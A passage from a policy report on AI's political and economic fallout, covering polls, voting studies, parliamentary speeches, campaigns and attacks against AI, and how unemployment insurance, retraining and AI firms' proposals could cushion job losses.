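At present the 3.2 per cent would probably divide more evenly between the parties. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. If the 3.2 per cent split in the ratio of 23 to 21, the Democrats' lead would grow by less than 0.2 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that two-thirds of adults disapproved of President Trump's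 handling of AI, but many of them would probably disapprove of his handling of most issues.

AI would matter more in elections if the parties offered clearly different policies, and their voters are starting to differ. Among Democrats, 76 per cent think AI is developing too fast, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) finds a similar gap, with 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious. The gap is only seven points on Pew's broader question. AI could become another partisan issue, which would add to grade 1 instability, but for now most Democrats and most Republicans want it to slow down.

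### Do threatened workers turn to populists?

The most direct evidence comes from *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, conducted in June and July 2026. Julian Jacobs works at Oxford and Google DeepMind, and DeepMind supported the survey. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to replace their own job within ten years. Jacobs grouped workers by what they valued most about their jobs (pay, purpose, company or status) and compared those who felt more and less threatened within each group, adjusting for age, sex, education, income and country.

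In each of the four groups, there was no clear evidence that people who felt more threatened were more likely to support right-wing or populist parties. The largest estimate was for workers who valued status. If a quarter of these workers would otherwise vote for such parties, a one-standard-deviation increase in perceived threat would raise that share by about two percentage points, with a plausible range from just below zero to nearly five.

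Jacobs also asked respondents whether AI would harm jobs across their industry. Workers who expected this were, if anything, less likely to vote for these parties. Among those who worked mainly for a sense of purpose, a standard deviation more pessimism went with a fall in that likelihood from the same 25 per cent to about 21 per cent.

Perceived harm to an industry was more clearly linked to distrust, though Jacobs had data on this only from about 1,500 workers in Britain. Those who expected more harm believed more strongly that the political and economic system was rigged, by 0.15 to 0.30 standard deviations depending on the group. A shift of 0.2 would move an average person past about 8 per cent of the population. Among workers who valued pay or purpose most, those who expected more harm were also more favourable to redistribution, by about 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations, and somewhat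 more willing to tear down existing institutions.

These are correlations, and people who already think the system is rigged may expect the worst from AI. Some people who expect to lose their own job to AI also seem to be enthusiastic about the technology. Among workers who expected AI to replace them, roughly half of those motivated by purpose, company or status thought it would improve the availability of work in their industry. It is unlikely that all of them felt threatened, so their answers could hide a real link between feeling threatened and voting. The Indian respondents were also unusually urban and well educated.

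Anelli and colleagues found that industrial robots did increase support for the radical right in western Europe. This doesn't contradict Jacobs's result, because they measured how vulnerable people's likely occupations were to robots, whereas Jacobs measured what people believed about AI. Voters' choices also depend on what the parties offer them.

### How politicians talk about AI and work

Radical-right parties have so far made little use of the fear that AI will take jobs. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analysed 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for AI-related terms, then used a language model to pick out 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work and to classify each speaker's argument. The model's relevance labels matched a human coder's in 98 per cent of test cases.

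Among speeches that took a clear view of AI, 80 to 86 per cent of those by radical-right, conservative and liberal politicians described it as an opportunity. About nine in ten radical-left speeches described it as a threat. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often, and Greens leaned towards threats. Workers who fear being replaced by AI therefore have little reason to prefer the radical right on that issue, which may help explain why Jacobs found no clear link. Radical-right parties could quickly change their position if visible job losses made it worthwhile.

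Speeches about AI and work are still a small share of the total, though they grew from about 0.2 per cent in 2023 to just under 0.6 per cent in early 2026. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55 per cent were to invest in AI or speed its adoption, 22 per cent to regulate or restrict it, 21 per cent to train people, and only 2 per cent to compensate those who lose out. Even the calls for regulation were more often about copyright and creative work than about protecting other workers from displacement.

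Many voters want AI to slow down, while most politicians who discuss it want to speed it up. That could feed the belief that neither party can be trusted. But Chueri and Törnberg caution that the surveys and speeches cover different countries and periods, so comparing them cannot prove that parliaments are ignoring their voters. Speeches are also not laws, though parties in government, which have more say over laws, were more favourable to AI than parties in opposition.

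### Who is campaigning against AI, and why

Opponents of AI have several different grievances, and the largest local movement is the one least connected with the four shocks.

| Campaign | Main grievances | Related shock |
|---|---|---|
| Residents opposing data centres | Electricity bills, water, noise, land, tax breaks | Mostly none |
| Unions | Replacement of members, digital copies of their work or voices | Jobs |
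| Parents and child-safety groups | Sexual content, dependence, suicide | Children and mental health |
| Groups that want to halt advanced AI | Loss of human control, extinction | Mostly none |

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, estimates that local opposition blocked or delayed American data centres worth $64 billion between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion worth in the following three months. Many of these projects were only delayed, and developers sometimes move a rejected project to the next county.

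Residents have some reason to blame data centres for their bills. PJM, which runs the electricity grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. The price it pays rose more than ninefold between the 2024–25 and 2025–26 auctions. PJM's independent market monitor attributed 63 per cent of the later auction's cost, or $9.3 billion, to existing and expected data centres. Households pay part of this cost whether or not AI affects their jobs.

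Electricity prices have already influenced elections. In November 2025, Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's power companies, each with more than 60 per cent of the vote. Republicans usually win these races. The Democrats campaigned on rising bills and criticised the cost of serving data centres, but Georgians were also paying for a nuclear plant that had gone far over budget.

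Data centres also became prominent in major races before the November 2026 midterms, as Ortutay and Sanders report. Votes in these races are weak evidence about the four shocks, because someone who rejects a candidate over a data centre may be worried about electricity bills. Midterm voters also tend to punish the president's party whatever the issue. Money from AI companies and investors makes the races harder to interpret. Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stricter ones.

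Unions focus much more directly on jobs. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on studios' use of AI to write scripts. Video game performers later went on strike for almost a year, largely over digital copies of their voices and movements. The Teamsters, who represent many lorry drivers, want laws requiring a person on board driverless lorries. Such campaigns can turn workers' fear of being replaced into contracts and laws.

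Concern for children has brought politicians from both parties together. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure intended to block state regulation of AI for years. Child-safety campaigners, musicians and state governments were among the measure's strongest opponents. They won through ordinary politics, so the episode is better evidence that institutions can respond than that they are breaking down.

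Proposals to halt AI combine several of these grievances. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to suspend construction of new AI data centres. The previous October, Sanders had published a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. His committee staff based that figure on ChatGPT's assessment of what AI could do in each occupation, so it is weak evidence about job losses. But the report does show that fear of job losses helped to motivate the bill.

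In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced another bill, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to the magazine Reason. Neither bill has become law. Groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt, mainly worry about losing control of AI. They can gain support from people worried about their jobs, but a ban aimed only at future superintelligence would not stop firms from replacing staff with today's models.

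### What is known about the attacks

Early on 10 April 2026, an attacker threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Soon afterwards, police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. Federal prosecutors say he was carrying a document that opposed AI, discussed human extinction and listed people in the industry. His lawyers said he was having a mental health crisis. The prosecutors' allegations suggest that his motive was fear of extinction, and nothing in them suggests that he had lost a job to AI. PauseAI condemned the attack.

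Four days earlier, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre. A note left at the door read "No Data Centers". The note strongly suggests a dispute about local development, although it can't establish on its own who fired or why. Nobody was hurt in either attack.

Other violence is easy to mistake for opposition to AI. Protesters in Los Angeles burned several of Waymo's driverless taxis in June 2025, but they had gathered to oppose immigration raids. The cars were convenient targets, and some protesters also distrusted the cameras on them.

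The April attacks were political violence, which belongs to grade 2, but two isolated attacks do not put a country at that grade as weeks of rioting did in France. In the United States, AI contributes mostly at grade 1, by adding a new source of distrust to a country that was already divided, though even there its share is hard to measure. Nothing in the evidence on protests, elections or attacks resembles grade 3.

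### Can fear of job loss unsettle politics before the jobs go?

Fear has already changed what some people do. Students have moved away from computer science, and unions have gone on strike over software that had replaced few of their members. Some of the extra votes for the radical right that Anelli and colleagues found may also have come from people who still had jobs but felt insecure.

Some evidence also suggests that fear alone has little effect. In experiments published in 2019, the political scientist Baobao Zhang told Americans about the jobs that automation might eliminate, and this hardly changed the policies they supported. The experiments predate today's chatbots, and reading a short message is much less frightening than watching a colleague lose their job. But the results fit with Jacobs's finding that people who expect to be replaced don't vote very differently from others.

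Fear could also act as one of Noah Smith's buffers. If local opposition made computing power scarcer, firms would have less reason to automate and workers would have more time to adjust.

The greater political risk may be that people blame AI for losses it did not cause. Voters react to what they believe happened to their jobs, and companies sometimes cite AI when they cut staff for other reasons. If a few large employers did this in an ordinary recession, they could convince millions of people that AI had taken their jobs. The backlash might be nearly as strong as if it really had, and restricting AI would do little to bring those jobs back.

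## Could governments absorb the shocks in time?

A government can absorb a shock if its support reaches the people affected, starts soon enough, and can still be funded when wages bring in less tax. The United States was able to fund its support during the pandemic. Its weaknesses are reach and speed, because it relies mainly on unemployment insurance, which Congress designed in 1935 for people who had lost a steady job.

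### How unemployment insurance works

Each American state runs its own unemployment insurance scheme and funds it by taxing employers on part of each worker's wages. Claimants must generally have lost a job through no fault of their own, be looking for work and have earned enough in a recent "base period", according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation. Benefits replace roughly half of earlier pay, up to a cap. The cap ranges from $235 a week in Mississippi to $1,152 in Washington state, according to NELP, a workers' rights group. The average payment was $492 a week in the year to July 2026, and 36 per cent of recipients used up their benefits, according to the U.S. Department of Labor.

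Most US states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, but 16 pay for fewer, and Florida, Tennessee and three others stop at 12, according to CBPP's *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* The Extended Benefits programme adds weeks when a state's unemployment is high, but no state qualified in late 2026.

In Germany, unemployed people who have paid into the national insurance scheme for at least 12 of the previous 30 months receive 60 per cent of their usual take-home pay, or 67 per cent if they have a child. With a long enough contribution record, the benefit lasts a year for people under 50 and up to two years for those aged 58 or over. Health and pension insurance continue throughout.

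In this example, a 45-year-old marketing manager loses a job that paid $78,000 or €78,000 a year. Her husband earns $600 or €600 a week, their son is at school, and their daughter has just graduated and can't find work. The American figures come from the formulas in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2025). The German figure assumes she paid about €1,250 a month in income tax.

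| | Weekly benefit | Share of her former gross pay | Longest duration | Most she could receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | $275 | 18% | 12 weeks | $3,300 |
| California | $450 | 30% | 26 weeks | $11,700 |
| Washington state | About $750 | 50% | 26 weeks | About $19,500 |
| Germany | About €610 | 41% | 12 months | About €31,800 |

In Florida the household's weekly income falls from $2,100 to $875, then to $600 after three months. Benefit caps hurt well-paid office workers most, and AI is most likely to displace those same workers.

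### Whom it misses

The daughter receives nothing in any of the three states because she has no past earnings. In Germany she has no insurance claim either. The German employment agency's leaflet *Merkblatt für Arbeitslose* directs people without a claim to a means-tested allowance. But if she is under 25 and lives at home, the authorities count her parents' income too.

New entrants made up 9 per cent of unemployed Americans in February 2026, according to YCharts' *US Unemployment as Percent of Total Unemployed*. That share would be about 640,000 of the 7.1 million people Moody's Analytics' *United States* lists as unemployed in June. The best-documented harm from AI so far is to young people who were never hired, so the system does not cover the group that seems to need it first.

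Unemployment insurance also misses most other unemployed people. Only 27 per cent of the unemployed received benefits in 2024, according to NELP's *Boosting Economic Resilience*, and the share ranged from under 9 per cent in Kentucky to nearly 59 per cent in Minnesota. Some of the rest had left a job voluntarily or run out of benefits, and others never applied. The gap between the two states suggests that rules and paperwork matter a great deal, and states can change both without Congress.

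### How quickly support starts

German workers must tell the employment agency that their job is ending three months beforehand, or within three days of finding out if they have less notice. They can apply for unemployment benefits about two weeks in advance, and their entitlement begins on the day they register as unemployed, which can be the first day without work. American states usually make a first payment within a few weeks, but a surge of claims can overwhelm them. According to Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), many states' old computer systems buckled in 2020, and those states took months to deliver emergency extensions.

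Congress can act fast when a slump is obvious. It passed its main pandemic relief law within weeks of the first shutdowns. In June 2008, six months after a recession began, it extended jobless benefits although unemployment was only 5.6 per cent. But it let that extension lapse several times in 2010 while unemployment was above 9 per cent. A gradual loss of office jobs, with no lockdown or bank failure to mark its start, would probably get a slower response than the pandemic or the 2008 recession did.

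People are also staying on unemployment benefits longer. Macaluso (2026) reports in *What Unemployment Insurance Claims Can — and Cannot — Tell Us* that the typical spell lasted 8.2 weeks in mid-2026, up from 6.5 in 2022. Fewer people are losing their jobs, so the longer spells have not shown up in the total number of claims.

### Do retraining and wage insurance work?

Many of the bills in Congress would pay for training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). The evidence for training is moderately good, but most of the benefit comes after the first year. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 studies of programmes for unemployed people around the world. They found that training raised participants' employment rate by about 2 percentage points in the first year after a course ended, and by 6 to 7 points after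 that.

The closest American precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for training and longer benefits for people who lost their jobs to imports. Ben Hyman compared similar workers who did and didn't get help because some officials judged applications more leniently than others. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, although their annual advantage had disappeared by the end. An earlier evaluation by the research firm Mathematica found that participants were still earning less than similar workers after four years, partly because they had spent so long in training. Both findings could be right about different participants, but neither is much reason to expect quick relief. Congress let the programme's authority to accept new groups of workers lapse in 2022.

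Courses that employers help to design do better. In trials reviewed by Lawrence Katz and colleagues, they raised earnings by 14 to 39 per cent in the year after training. These courses prepared people for particular jobs with local vacancies and screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, so a government could not expect the same results if it enrolled everyone who had lost an office job.

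Wage insurance works faster because it rewards people for taking a new job. Under the trade programme, workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from $48,000 a year to $40,000 would get $4,000 a year. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit. Eligibility raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years and earnings by about $18,000 over four years. They calculated that the scheme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments.

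Canadian and German trials of similar schemes were less encouraging. Wage insurance also doesn't help graduates who have no previous wage to insure. Like retraining, it works only if employers have vacancies. Anthropic concedes that retraining and better job matching may not restore full employment if AI can replace people across most of the economy.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic published its framework in June 2026. It links each set of policies to a level of American unemployment.

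| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all citizens, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retain staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people who have exhausted them or can't find a first job, rules on the pace of displacement |
| Above past peaks | Lasting income support and new taxes, presented as options to study |

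The obvious weakness is that the payments are triggered by the unemployment rate. In Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, office and professional employment falls by nearly 4 per cent, but unemployment reaches only 4.6 per cent. Graduates could go without work for years before the payments designed for them began. Anthropic replies that governments should also watch wages, underemployment, workforce participation and labour's share of national income. But it sets no thresholds for these, so governments would still have to decide when they were bad enough to start payments.

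The top tier is even vaguer. Gizmodo took it to mean unemployment above 25 per cent, the level of the Great Depression, and Anthropic says it isn't ready to recommend specific policies for it. Admitting this is more honest than offering false precision, but new taxes take time to design, and a government facing record unemployment would have almost no prepared policies to work from.

Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees it. By the time the framework came out, it and OpenAI had both announced moves towards selling shares to the public (Fortune, 2026). The proposed investment accounts could hold shares in AI companies, which would give those companies millions of new investors and give voters a stake in their profits. Anthropic says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends, and it commits $350 million to research and a fellowship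 programme, about 1 per cent of what American states paid in ordinary unemployment benefits in 2025. All this is a reason to test the proposals against evidence from people who don't sell AI, though it doesn't make the proposals wrong.

### Taxing AI and sharing its profits

OpenAI published its own policy ideas in April 2026, including a public wealth fund, taxes on automation and safety nets that start automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes these ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". In August the company gave grants to 14 independent projects to develop and test such ideas, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

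Critics of a robot tax point out that nobody can say exactly what counts as a robot, since even an accountant's spreadsheet replaced clerks. Bridgewater's proposed tax on AI use avoids that problem, but it would tax a tutoring program and a program that replaces tutors at the same rate. Taxing profits or capital gains is more precise, though companies can shift profits abroad and investors can delay selling their shares. A government could combine several modest taxes so that a company that avoided one would still owe others.

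A wealth fund would give citizens a share of the gains without officials having to work out who lost a job to AI, but it would take a long time to matter. If a fund held $600 billion of shares and paid out 4 per cent a year, each of about 340 million Americans would receive roughly $70 a year. If AI shares then crashed, as Stiglitz fears they could, the fund would shrink just as people lost their jobs. Supporters can answer that governments should therefore start early and buy a broad range of shares, and that the fund was never meant to replace unemployment benefits.

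### What legislators have proposed

In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill that would set national minimum standards for unemployment insurance and pay benefits for 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that the bill would also create a "jobseeker's allowance" for people outside the present system, such as gig workers, and provide up to 26 more weeks of support for people who retrain after technology displaces them. A separate proposal would tax data centres to raise money for workers. The allowance could close the gap for graduates, depending on its eligibility rules.

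Wyden's party did not control the Senate, so the bill had poor prospects when he introduced it. Some economists worry that longer benefits discourage people from looking for work. Anthropic cites research showing that longer benefits had little such effect in the 2007–2009 recession or the pandemic, though vacancies were scarce for much of both periods.

The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* warns that a separate programme for workers displaced by AI would have trouble deciding who qualifies and would depend on Congress to keep renewing it, which is how Trade Adjustment Assistance stalled. A laid-off designer, for example, can't easily prove that they lost work to software rather than to a competitor. Strengthening ordinary unemployment insurance avoids the need for such proof, and there is little harm in also helping people whose job losses have nothing to do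 with AI.

Other proposals would first improve the data on how AI affects jobs. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner would make large companies report to the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off, hired, retrained or decided not to replace because of AI. Employers may not know these numbers or may not want to disclose them. When New York added a question about automation to its layoff notices in March 2025, no company answered yes in the first few months. Even so, counting unfilled posts would show where jobs had disappeared without layoffs, and officials could check companies' answers against payroll and usage data.

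In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. He acknowledges that American union membership is at a historic low, but hopes the scheme would raise it by bringing unemployed people into contact with unions. Danish and Swedish unions have long recruited members through unemployment funds. Such a fund might also give a political voice to graduates who have no workplace to organise in.

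Governments elsewhere have prepared to different degrees. Singapore pays full-time students aged 40 or over half their former income, up to 3,000 Singapore dollars a month for two years, which lets them retrain without living on savings. Britain set up a unit in January 2026 to study AI's effects on work. According to Semafor, Bloomberg reported that the Chinese government was preparing for massive job shocks and the US government was not.

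### Would growth pay for it?

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak argues that economic growth from AI could pay for a much larger safety net and still reduce the national deficit. The sums are plausible for a rich country. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, about 20 million Americans would be unemployed. Paying all of them the current average benefit for a year would cost about $520 billion. That is fifteen times what states paid in 2025, but less than 2 per cent of national income.

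Revenue is more of a problem, because most countries tax wages more heavily than profits and investment income. Suppose a country earns 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital, and taxes wages at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent. It collects 24. If workers' share falls to 45, it collects only 21.75, and the economy must grow by about 10 per cent to restore the lost revenue. That would take less than a year at the extreme scenario's growth rate of 15 per cent a year, but five years at an ordinary 2 per cent.

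Barak's argument therefore fails if AI replaces people without making the economy much more productive, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation. The growth must also raise tax revenue early enough. American companies can deduct the full cost of much of their new equipment at once, so firms that are still building data centres may pay little tax while their customers are already cutting staff. And a state has to be able to tax the gains. If AI replaces a call centre in Manila, most of the profit may appear in California, where the Philippine government can't tax it.

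Politicians must then agree to spend the money on displaced workers. Barak expects voters to insist on this, which is reasonable if most voters are suffering. But young graduates are a small group and vote less than older people, so they could lose several years of work without any government treating the problem as urgent.

### Therapists, teachers and exams

Even with enough money, governments can't quickly add trained mental health staff. In the extreme scenario, 2.4 million extra Americans could have psychological problems. If each had ten therapy sessions, and a therapist could provide 1,000 sessions a year, treating them all within a year would take 24,000 additional full-time therapists. More than a third of Americans already live in areas that the government classes as short of mental health professionals. An American psychiatrist trains for about eight years after a first degree.

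Some services can grow faster. England began a national programme of talking therapies in 2008 and trained about 3,600 new therapists in three years, partly by creating a role that took only a year to train for. Such a programme would help people with mild depression and anxiety after a job loss, but it would do less for patients with psychosis, who need a specialist team.

A national school curriculum takes far longer to change than a university's exams. England commissioned a review of its curriculum in July 2024 and plans to start teaching the revised version in September 2028, with exams on the new material later. By then, the AI models pupils use will be several generations newer than those the reviewers knew.

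Chatbot companies can respond faster than any ministry when their products harm children or vulnerable adults. A regulator can make them do so, but only if it has staff who can test products as they change. Governments' slowness may therefore matter less for children and mental health than for jobs and schooling, where thousands of separate employers, colleges and agencies have to act.

Governments would also have to draw on the same people and money to respond to each shock. Teachers and carers are scarce, and Anthropic suggests paying higher benefits to displaced workers who move into such jobs. This could reduce both unemployment and the shortages, although a displaced marketing worker would still need a year or more of training to teach, and may not want to.

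### What would slowing down buy?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay accompanying Anthropic's proposals, Amodei argues that policy can slow job losses and support the people affected, giving society time to work out what people should live for if they work less. Anthropic says that at around 10 per cent unemployment it would support rules to manage the pace of displacement. It wants the rules to apply to every company, because a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals.

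Cutting jobs more slowly would spare many workers a layoff. Suppose 10 per cent of a firm's staff leave each year and AI lets it shrink by 27 per cent. Over three years, it can do this without layoffs by not replacing people who leave. If it does so in one year, it must lay off 17 per cent of its staff. Graduates gain less because the firm stops hiring in both cases, but spreading out the cuts gives them a better chance of finding work elsewhere.

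Slowing AI development would postpone the growth that is supposed to pay for support, along with AI's benefits to patients and customers. The *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* essay also points out that if companies had to stop releasing new models but could keep selling existing ones, they might compete even harder for customers during the pause, which could speed up displacement. Children would be no safer, since they already have the products that worry their parents.

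Barak mainly doubts whether societies would use the extra time, and past experience partly supports him. American states learned in 2020 that their benefit systems could not cope, yet six years later 16 of them still offer less than the standard 26 weeks of benefits. Congress has known for decades that the Social Security trust fund will run short in the 2030s and has not fixed it. In 1983 it acted only when the fund was months from running out.

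Governments do better when they have a fixed date and a budget. In the late 1990s, companies and states repaired most of the software that could not handle the year 2000, because everyone knew when it would fail. In 2020 Germany set 2038 as the latest date for ending coal power, with up to €40 billion for the affected regions and payments to support older workers until retirement. A pause in AI deployment would have no such deadline unless legislators set one. Two years would be enough to replace a state's benefits software or train a class of therapists, if the money were available from the first day.
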